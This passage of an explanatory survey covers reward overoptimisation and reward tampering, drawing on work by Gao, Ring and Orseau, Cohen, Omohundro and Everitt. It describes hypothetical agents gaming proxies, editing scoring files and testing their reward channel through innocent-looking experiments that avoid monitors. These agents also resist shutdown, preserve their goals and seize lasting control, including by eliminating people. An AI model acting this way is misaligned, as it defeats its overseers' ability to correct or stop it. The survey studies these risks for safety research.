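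They attribute the shape of the curve to two effects. The first is luck, which contributes to any high score if the proxy is the true reward plus independent random noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the apparent gain is real. The true reward still rises with the proxy in this case, so luck alone cannot explain a decline. They attribute the decline mainly to the second effect, which is that the proxy becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn to favour longer answers because they were better in its training examples, and continue to favour length when answers are already too long.

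Gao and colleagues also found evidence against the expectation that more capable systems exploit a proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and true reward. But they compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its proxy. They warn that the curve may not hold for models that can, the kind the five-premise argument is about.

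Later work has mostly supported the curve while leaving its exact formula open. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning version of the formula also fits methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite a proof that best-of-n over-optimises when n is large and the reward model's error stays fixed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Best-of-Poisson, a close relative of best-of-n that comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and divergence. Even a perfectly efficient method would still optimise the proxy, so inefficient selection does not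 explain the decline.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, a fraction p of answers relevant to each prompt, and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

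σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K matches the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy gains nothing, because the data contain no more information about which answers are better. More data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%, even if every answer is relevant to every prompt.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and, as in the original study, a model in place of human judges, here one with 70 billion parameters. The best true reward that each proxy could deliver grew as √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation, or about 95% to 96% when they added realistic noise to the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its precise form. They searched at most 8,192 answers per prompt, so larger searches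 remain untested.

### Do real systems search hard enough?

A common objection is that no real system finds the global maximum of its reward function, because training improves a policy in small steps and can get stuck. This is a good objection to the most extreme scenarios, such as Yudkowsky's encryption devices, which require an agent that can search through very unusual plans. It is weaker against ordinary reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues' definition requires only that some change raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, and Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall while choosing among at most tens of thousands of answers.

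Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. They compare an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there, useless but safe, with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images. The second robot would rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images. They argue that a fixed objective based only on outcomes tends to lead a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

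The result covers cases where competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal is assumed to be much worse than doing nothing, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that assumption. It also partly supports the objection, because in the model random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

Another objection is that a proxy can be wrong without becoming harmful when it is strongly optimised. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, for example, the ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward, given the comparisons seen so far. An answer unlike anything in the data gets only an average score, so optimisation doesn't favour it. Since the proxy's average score equals the average true reward for any policy, further optimisation never lowers the true reward on average, and the gains level off.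 This depends on having the right assumptions about how rewards are distributed. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained seem instead to have applied patterns from their data, such as a preference for length, to cases where those patterns no longer held.

### Quantilizers

If strong optimisation is the problem, designers could build a system that optimises less. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a precise design for this, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution over actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. If the base distribution is human actions and q = 1%, the quantilizer's action is typical of the best 1% of human attempts.

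The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any harm that takes values of zero or more,

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

If human attempts at a task cause an average of $10 in damage, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes at most $1,000 on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harm is or includes it in the reward function. A maximiser has no such bound, because it may always choose an action that humans almost never take.

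Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The chance that a given answer appears among n samples is at most n times its chance in one sample, so expected harm rises at most n-fold. At n = 60,000, this guarantee is weak because it allows expected harm to rise 60,000-fold.

However, a quantilizer rarely does much better than the base distribution. If the quality of attempts is normally distributed, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.01% average about 4. Moving from 1% to 0.01% therefore gains 1.3 standard deviations but allows a hundred times as much expected harm. The guarantee also weakens over long tasks. If a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses each of ten steps separately, some ten-step plans could become 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution.

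The bound also protects only against harms that are rare under the starting policy. Suppose the coding agent's starting policy special-cases tests in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts score highest. A quantilizer with q = 1% would then special-case the tests every time.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Training language models on human feedback commonly involves a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The training procedure maximises

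expected proxy reward − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to where it began. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It prevented some over-optimisation but did not improve the true reward available at any given distance, although they caution that this could depend on their training settings. A penalty strong enough to stop the decline can therefore also stop the policy short of its peak.

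A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true reward than that policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

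Suppose, for example, that the starting policy produces an answer with a mistaken score of 1,000 once in a billion samples, and one with a mistaken score of 100,000 once in 10¹⁵. A policy that gives the first answer 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by 10, at a divergence from the starting policy of about 0.15 nats. A policy that gives the second answer 0.01% of the time gains the same 10 at a divergence of about 0.002 nats, so exploiting the more extreme error takes less divergence even though the error is rarer.

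With *light-tailed* errors, such as normally distributed ones, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, gave an ordinary chat model's answers scores that looked roughly normally distributed, with no sign of heavy tails. They then searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring for those models, though they warn that future sources of reward could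 have heavier tails. Their theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and they think training would more often increase both the reward and the divergence than find one of these policies.

According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues find that a KL penalty on a policy's choice of actions can also be ineffective, and propose penalising changes in how often the policy visits each situation. A penalty on actions could miss a driver who steers very slightly to the left at every moment, because each action barely changes even though the car eventually leaves the road.

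Their assumption that the proxy correlates with the true reward also supports a guarantee. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average under the reference policy of (π/π_ref − 1)², with π and π_ref here standing for how often each policy visits a situation and acts in a given way. The square root is the most that the uncorrelated part of the proxy could have contributed. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 at χ² = 4 guarantees a true gain of at least 1. The same gain at χ² = 25 guarantees nothing.

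Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare, extreme exploits much more than KL divergence does. In the example of the mistaken scores, it is about 100,000 for the first policy and 10 million for the second, so exploiting the more extreme error now brings the larger penalty. However, the penalty also discourages good strategies that the reference policy almost never uses. The guarantee fails if the errors are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, because the correlation is then undefined.

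The coding agent can pass at most ten tests, so heavy tails are less of a concern than a hack that the starting policy already uses fairly often. If the starting policy special-cases tests in 1% of attempts, training can raise that to 100% with a divergence of only 4.6 nats, which is less than that of best-of-1,000 sampling. A penalty that ruled this out would also rule out many legitimate improvements that need the same divergence.

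## Why an ideal reward maximiser would interfere with its reward

The policies that Gao and colleagues trained could exploit a reward model's errors, but they could not change the score directly. Theorists who study reward tampering ask what a reward maximiser would do if it could. Premise 3 (motivation) holds for such an agent by design. The agents they study observe their reward at every step and use it to learn how the world works.

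### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a thought experiment in which such agents have a *delusion box*. Everything an agent observes passes through the box, and at each step the agent chooses an action and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to change any observation, including the reward.

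Ring and Orseau considered four variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run it, but it is useful for working out what an agent with a given goal would do if its intelligence were not a limitation.

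| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Yes, to set its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged from its observations | Yes, to show itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

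For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. The maximum reward is 1. Using the box earns at least P on average, since it earns 1 if the box exists. Leaving the box alone earns at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect score in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

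P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.8, the calculated threshold is about 83%. The true threshold may be much lower, because the calculation compares the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone.

The goal-seeking agent can need far less confidence, because it values success half as much for every step of delay. If real success takes ten steps and faked success takes three, it will use the box once it thinks the box has more than a 2⁻⁷ chance of existing, or about 0.8%.

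The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world accurately. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace its reward, so it still observes the world accurately and can still plan. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user whose reasoning stays intact.

That difference matters in a second version of the model, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case, the reinforcement-learning agent's best policy is then identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact. The reinforcement-learning agent already receives the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if something stops it from running the box.

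They suggest that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, since it alone behaves as designed. But it is designed to learn about the world, and it has no reason to do any other task people want done.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, demonstrated the reinforcement-learning case with a computable approximation of AIXI in a gridworld, a small maze of square tiles. The agent normally earned reward by finding a dispenser, but one tile let it alter its sensors so that every later observation came with a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent, which could plan six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser until that tile came within range, then went straight to it and did nothing useful afterwards. The experiment illustrates the argument but is not evidence for premise 3, because Aslanides programmed the agent to maximise reward.

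Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe that the delusion box exists. They do not explain why an agent that has always earned its reward as intended would suspect that there was another way to get it, or why it would check.

### The world or the message

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent learning its goal from rewards faces an ambiguity. A reward signals that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that its goal is the signal itself.

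Michael Cohen explains the problem with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers have solved the problem of measuring what they want, and no plan can make the box display a high number while the world gets worse.

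The agent still has to work out what its reward depends on. Its reward could equal the number on the box (the *world hypothesis*, or Cohen's "distal model") or the number the camera records (the *message hypothesis*, or Cohen's "proximal model"). If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same, so both hypotheses fit all the past data.

The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The world hypothesis predicts a reward equal to the number on the box, and the message hypothesis predicts a reward equal to the number on the paper. The second prediction will be correct, because the agent's program treats whatever arrives from the camera as reward. No experiment could give the opposite result, because the agent can observe reward only through this channel.

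The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen describes in the interview roughly as follows.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the world hypothesis.
4. Experiments that would separate the hypotheses are cheap.
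5. The agent's range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a contest, if winning is possible.

Under assumptions 1 and 3, the agent takes both hypotheses seriously. Under assumptions 2 and 4, it tests them and as a result tries to maximise the number the camera sees. Assumption 5 means it has a way to keep that number high indefinitely, and assumption 6 means people who object are unlikely to stop it.

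### What a test is worth

Even a slight suspicion may justify a test. Suppose the coding agent is now an ideal reward maximiser, sees its score after every bug, and has 1,000 bugs ahead of it. The tests use fresh inputs, so a lookup table no longer works. Honest fixes pass eight tests out of ten and earn 0.8 each. If the message hypothesis is true, editing the scoring file would earn 1.0 each time. The agent can find out by using one bug for an experiment, which at worst earns nothing, 0.8 less than an honest fix.

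If the agent gives the message hypothesis a probability p, the expected gain from the experiment is

p × (1.0 − 0.8) × 999

because a positive result would raise its reward by 0.2 on each of the remaining 999 bugs. After a negative result, it would simply go back to honest fixes. With p at 10%, the expected gain is about 20, compared with a cost of 0.8. The experiment is worthwhile whenever p is above roughly 0.4%.

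This threshold is far below the 83% from Ring and Orseau's formula, because an agent that can try interference once and then return to honest work risks very little. But it is sensitive to the details of the example, as these variations show.

| Change to the example | Testing pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The agent has only 10 bugs ahead of it | 44% |
| Honest fixes earn 0.99 instead of 0.8 | 9.9% |
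| The test has a 1% chance of causing a permanent shutdown | 4.4% |
| The test has a 20% chance of causing a permanent shutdown | Never |

A reflective system may not need a test. If it has read how its designers built the reward channel, it may already be nearly certain that editing the file would work. It would also learn this from an accident, for example if the scoring script once crashed and reported ten for a program that the system knew was broken.

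### From a test to permanent control

After a successful test, the agent's designers may notice the edited file, restore it and shut the agent down, in which case it would lose all its future reward. An agent that wants as much reward as possible over a long period therefore has a reason to make sure that nobody can undo the change.

University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the 2022 paper, describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, and might then eliminate anyone who could take the photograph down. Even if nobody was in the way, it could always use more energy to protect the camera, for instance against a comet, and people need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen argues that the agent would take such precautions even to cut the chance of losing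 its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, because its goal doesn't penalise energy use in itself.

One of the podcast's hosts objected that an agent clever enough to defend itself against comets would surely find it easier to change its own code, for instance by permanently setting the memory cell for its reward to the maximum. This would be easier, but Cohen replied that it would not be enough, because people could still switch off the computer the next day. The agent would have to secure the computer as well.

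The other host asked whether the argument depended on the ambiguity about reward, since any agent with a goal, even exactly the right one, has some reason to stop people from interfering. Cohen agreed that an agent convinced of the world hypothesis might seek power to make sure things went well. But with the magic box, that agent would maximise its reward by making the world better. If its reward came from a person's satisfaction, taking over the world might not satisfy that person. An agent that believed the message hypothesis would have no such reason to care how people fare.

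### Long-term planning

The example with ten bugs shows how much the argument depends on a long horizon. With only five bugs left, a test could at best break even, because it would give up 0.8 for at most four gains of 0.2. Taking lasting control of a reward channel would presumably take far longer than a single test.

Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave as the paper describes, and says that such agents are already in use. The argument therefore applies to agents that plan over long periods, and whether developers will build them depends on which tasks they want done. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating these agents through mandatory reporting and controls on their production.

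### How strong a bias would be enough?

Assumption 3 fails for some agents. A chess program could in principle consider the hypothesis that it is running on a computer on Earth and gets reward when that computer registers a win. But "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis, and it is hard to see how the program could test the first hypothesis through chess moves. Cohen expects a chess program to treat the simpler hypothesis as settled.

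AIXI halves a hypothesis's starting weight for every additional bit in the program that describes it. Suppose that the coding agent does the same, and that the two hypotheses differ only in length. If the message hypothesis is seven bits longer, the agent gives it a probability of about 0.8%, which is high enough to make testing worthwhile. At eight bits, the probability is just under 0.4%, which is too low. If the agent had a million bugs ahead of it instead of a thousand, it would test when the difference was up to 17 bits.

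Even with the longer horizon, this is about the information in two characters of text. For the chess program, the message hypothesis has to include a planet with computers on it, which takes vastly more information. An agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and files. It can use the same model for both hypotheses and change only which number in it counts as reward. The difference could then be a few bits in either direction, and it also depends on the programming language, so nobody can tell which hypothesis is simpler by counting bits.

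Designers could try to create the bias deliberately. One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen pointed out that the designers would need a signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a new message hypothesis, that its reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original, and he thought that enough such measures might make the message hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider. He knew of no demonstration that this would work, but wanted people to investigate it.

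Some critics argue that a system trained with rewards may simply aim to win at chess, without having any beliefs about reward. Cohen thinks this amounts to saying that the agent is certain its reward comes from winning, which would mean that assumption 3 fails. He thinks the critics still have to explain where such a strong bias would come from.

### Cheap tests and workable plans

Cohen thinks assumption 4 is very likely to hold, because a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little expected reward. In the coding example, the main drawback of testing is the risk of being caught. A 1% risk of permanent shutdown raises the threshold for testing more than tenfold, and a 20% risk makes testing pointless even for an agent that is sure it would work. Close monitoring could therefore deter a reward maximiser if the agent expects to be caught.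 But an advanced agent would look for experiments that seem innocent, and monitoring wouldn't prevent accidents that reveal the answer.

When asked whether somewhat less advanced agents might cause smaller disasters, Cohen doubted that the argument would carry over. An agent that cannot prevent people from shutting it down would lose long-run reward by doing anything that looks bad. The theory therefore does not predict that crude tampering by today's models will grow steadily into permanent tampering. A far-sighted maximiser too weak to prevent shutdown would behave well and wait, so it would look much like a system with no interest in its reward channel.

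Assumption 5 is the hardest to assess because it concerns plans nobody has found. Cohen agrees that taking over the world is very hard, and large groups of people have tried and failed. But he expects that an agent with enough possible actions could do it, and that being smarter than its opponents would be decisive. Someone who thinks physical resources or human institutions matter more than intelligence has good reason to doubt this assumption. The agent does not need to control the whole world if a smaller plan would protect its reward, but Cohen argues that a smaller plan would leave people able to intervene.

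Cohen argues that several slightly weaker agents could not be relied on to guard a powerful one if they are reward maximisers too, because the powerful agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them and they have no reason to refuse. Rewarding a guard for keeping the other agent's reward low would rule out this deal, but he expects that arrangement to be unstable because it works only while neither agent gains an advantage. For example, if both agents act by persuading people, the one that loses people's trust loses the contest.

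### Myopic agents

Cohen's most detailed proposal for avoiding this is *myopia*, which means making the agent maximise only near-term reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a design called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who asks it questions and rewards its answers. It maximises only the reward for the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. Its answers can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received all the reward it is maximising, so gaining power over the outside world would not increase that reward.

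This differs from the usual idea of confining an AI, in which the people who talk to it are outside and free to act while it is still pursuing its goal. BoMAI can also remember and learn from every previous episode while ignoring the reward from later ones.

The agent could still be dangerous if it came to believe that its reward depends on events outside the room. Cohen and his co-authors deal with this by penalising hypotheses that take more memory to compute. They assume that an accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true model, because it has to simulate a larger system. If so, and the penalty is severe enough, the agent will with high probability eventually settle permanently on harmless models. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least about as much reward as a human would in its place.

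Both results are about the long run, and the paper gives only informal reasons to expect safety before then. It argues that the agent will probably learn that rewards stop when the door opens well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The paper also describes BoMAI as "wildly intractable", so BoMAI is a guide to designing practical systems rather than something to build.

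Myopia does not remove the incentive to get reward dishonestly within an episode. BoMAI can still gain reward by convincing the operator of an incorrect answer. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people who find an answer faulty can change the procedure and try again, for instance by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal. This assumes that people discover the fault before they act irreversibly on the answer.

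The agent might also threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator rewards it. The authors think this threat would lack credibility, since the agent can affect that world only through the operator, who could leave and do nothing.

A short horizon is harder to rely on without the room. Cohen points out that an agent maximising its reward over the next hour could get more reward by breaking the clock, so that the hour never officially ends. Designers would then have to consider how long it takes to break the clock, which may take much less time than seizing power.

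The design also limits what people can get from the agent. The agent cannot act directly on the world, and its output is useful only as far as the operator understands it. A company could not use it to run a year-long project, for example.

### Imitation, pessimism and learning from behaviour

Cohen would prefer developers to avoid reward maximisation and use *imitation learning*, in which a system predicts what a person would do and does it. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making a very obvious prediction error. Other safety researchers dispute that advanced imitators would be safe, though Cohen has found none of their arguments convincing. A more practical objection is that good imitation produces roughly human performance, and many developers want more. Quantilizers can do somewhat better than humans, but Cohen warns that an imperfect model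 of human behaviour gives small probabilities to actions no human would take, and a quantilizer that selects very aggressively could pick one of them.

Another proposal, from Cohen and Hutter (2020) in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, is a pessimistic agent that considers a range of plausible hypotheses and judges each plan by the hypothesis that predicts the least reward for it. This agent rates interference poorly as long as the world hypothesis remains plausible, because under that hypothesis interference would not satisfy the people in charge. In the coding example, it would value the edited file at 0 and the honest fix at 0.8. It would not run the experiment even if it gave the message hypothesis a probability of 50%. This violates assumption 2, because the agent turns down information that a rational agent would give up some reward to get.

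A very pessimistic agent may refuse to do anything new. Cohen and Hutter's design therefore hands control to a human mentor when every option looks bad, and the agent gradually learns that what the mentor does is safe. According to Cohen, it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. How far it can outperform the mentor depends on how pessimistic it is, and designers would have to choose a level that rules out interference without ruling out useful new ideas. In Hear This Idea, he mentions RAMBO, a neural-network method that other researchers developed independently. It trains a policy to maximise reward against a model of the environment that is trained to minimise that reward while still fitting past data. He thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman, but this has not been demonstrated.

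In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent receives no reward signal. It watches what people do, infers what they were trying to achieve, and pursues that. Cohen argues that a similar ambiguity remains. The agent could infer that people acted for their own purposes, or that they acted in order to put human-like actions into its memory, since every recorded action had that effect. An agent that adopted the second explanation would have reason to control the machine that records people's actions. Cohen concedes that the agent may find this explanation less plausible from the start than it would find the message hypothesis under reinforcement learning.

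Bill Hibbard responds to the delusion box by changing what the agent values. An agent that calculates utility from its model of the world, instead of from its observations, gains nothing by feeding itself false observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading. It requires an accurate model of the world, but he argues that an agent without one would have much simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

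## Why an agent that judges by its present goals would leave its reward alone

The agents that Ring, Orseau and Cohen describe interfere with their reward because they care about the number itself. An agent with a different goal can use the same foresight to decide against interfering. For example, an agent that wants to win chess games and can rewrite its own goals can predict that it would win fewer games if it no longer wanted to win.

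### Goals as something to protect

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) applies this reasoning to his chess robot. If someone tried to change the robot's utility function so that it also valued checkers, the robot would resist because it would then play less chess. It would be content with the mixture of games after the change, but it decides using its present utility function, which gives checkers no weight. Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system because damage to it could turn all the system's future behaviour against its present goals.

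Such an agent would still change its goals if doing so served the goals it already had. A system that had become very poor might let a marketer pay it to care about promoting a product. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another case, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when taking it would harm the agent, and tells its enemies in order to deter them. Omohundro considers these cases rare. They show that the agent keeps its present goals only when doing so serves those goals.

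### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, each action combines an ordinary act in the world with a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. Utility runs from 0 to 1 at each step, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. They compared three agents that value plans differently.

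| Agent | Utility function it uses to score a future step | Who it expects to be acting by then | Attitude to rewriting its utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at that step | Either its present self or its changed self | Wants to |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present self | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its changed self | Avoids harmful changes |

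Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose γ is 0.9, good play earns 0.6 a step on average, and the agent would play carelessly and earn nothing once its utility no longer depended on the game. All three agents then value playing on without the command at 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

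The hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the maximum for any plan. The ignorant agent values it at 6, the same as playing on, because it assumes it will continue to play well. The realistic agent values it at only 0.6, because it counts one good move made in the same step as the rewrite and nothing afterwards.

A hedonistic agent that has rewritten its function might care only about surviving to enjoy the result, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. The theorems do not settle which. The ignorant agent is more likely to harm itself by accident, because it leaves the effects of its actions on its own future behaviour out of its plans and so has no reason to avoid them. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, for example, has changed how it will behave in future.

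Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the realistic agent is safe, in the sense that whatever the agent turns itself into continues to act optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its code, and its designers do not have to penalise self-modification. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because they define the agent's aim as the original utility that its choices will actually produce. The proof also shows that the goal survives any number of rewrites. But it assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify the agent itself, and a real system would have to learn this.

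### Must a rational agent judge by its present goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that rationality alone does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On their view, an agent is instrumentally rational if it takes the means to the goals it has, so an agent that drops a goal today and ignores it tomorrow never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time.

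In one of the paper's examples, as a critic simplifies it in the LessWrong discussion, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She does not press it, paints towards her goal for the first day, and stops on the second because she no longer has the goal.

The critic replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is choosing something that will prevent it. This objection is persuasive if her goal is for the wall to end up blue. Southan et al. reply that an agent can foresee that it will lose the goal and treat the later failure as irrelevant. An agent can coherently reason this way, but doing so amounts to having a different kind of goal, such as "paint the wall for as long as I want it blue".

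In another commenter's notation, one kind of agent maximises the sum of V₀(s_t) and the other maximises the sum of V_t(s_t), where V₀ is what the agent values now, V_t is what it will value at time t, and s_t is the state of the world at that time. The agent that maximises the sum of V_t(s_t) would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan denies that his argument concerns hedonistic agents, since he claims only that it would not be irrational for an agent to change its goals, not that it will do so.

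The same commenter expects developers to build the first kind of agent, partly because people are roughly like that and current AI systems seem to be too. Southan finds this plausible but says it relies on assumptions about particular systems, whereas Omohundro's argument was meant to cover almost any intelligent agent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that an analysis by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow still finds a bias towards preserving one's desires. Since this is only a bias and not a requirement, whether an agent judges by its present goals has to be settled for each agent.

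### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Even a realistic agent can tamper with its reward. The chess player's original utility function was the latest reward it received. A realistic version of the player would leave that function alone but could hack the chessboard program to give itself high rewards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues say that their theorem does not rule this out.

Everitt and Hutter (2018) argue in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that an agent that maximises its reward signal and foresees changes to itself will protect that goal but not the reward function that produces the signal. They imagine an automated system administrator that notices a variable in memory whose value matches its reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range. Goal preservation makes the tampering worse, because the agent then encrypts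 the system with its own key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

Their remedy is to have the agent predict future states of the world and score them with the reward function as it stands now. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues calls this *current-reward-function optimisation* and credits the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a theoretical program that could rewrite any part of its own code. Write R(S_t; Θ) for the reward that a function with settings Θ gives to the state S_t. A standard agent choosing at step k maximises

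Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

over the steps still to come, where Θ_t are the settings at each later step. The modified agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

where Θ_k are the settings at the moment of choice. Nothing the agent does can alter Θ_k, because any rewrite takes effect after the choice.

Their test case is a grid of tiles where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and can also change how much reward each one gives. Suppose ten steps remain and the current reward function gives 1 for each diamond delivered. The agent could deliver five diamonds, or it could rewrite the function to give 100 per step and deliver none.

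| How the agent scores the plans | Gather diamonds | Rewrite the function |
|---|---|---|
| By the function in force at each later step | 5 | 1,000 |
| By the present function | 5 | 0 |

Both agents can know that the rewrite is possible and predict exactly what it would do. They disagree only about whether the 1,000 counts.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a small experiment in which the reward function at first rewarded diamonds, but the agent could switch it to reward rocks, which were more plentiful. A standard reinforcement-learning agent quickly learned to make the switch and earned more reward. The modified agent did not tamper and did much better at collecting diamonds. It had learned separate estimates of how many rocks and diamonds it could deliver, and it acted on the estimate for whichever one the present function rewarded.

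The experiment shows that the design can work, although the researchers made it easy by telling the agent how to read the reward function. An agent that learns only from rewards cannot readily separate its predictions about the world from those about reward. Everitt and Hutter list this as an open problem for *model-free* agents, which learn the value of actions without building an explicit model of their environment.

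### Agents that protect a mistake

Scoring by the present function has both benefits and drawbacks when that function is wrong. In another version of the grid, the designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. A person on one tile corrects the function if the agent walks over that tile. Elsewhere in the grid, the agent can change the settings itself. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best possible agent of each type would do.

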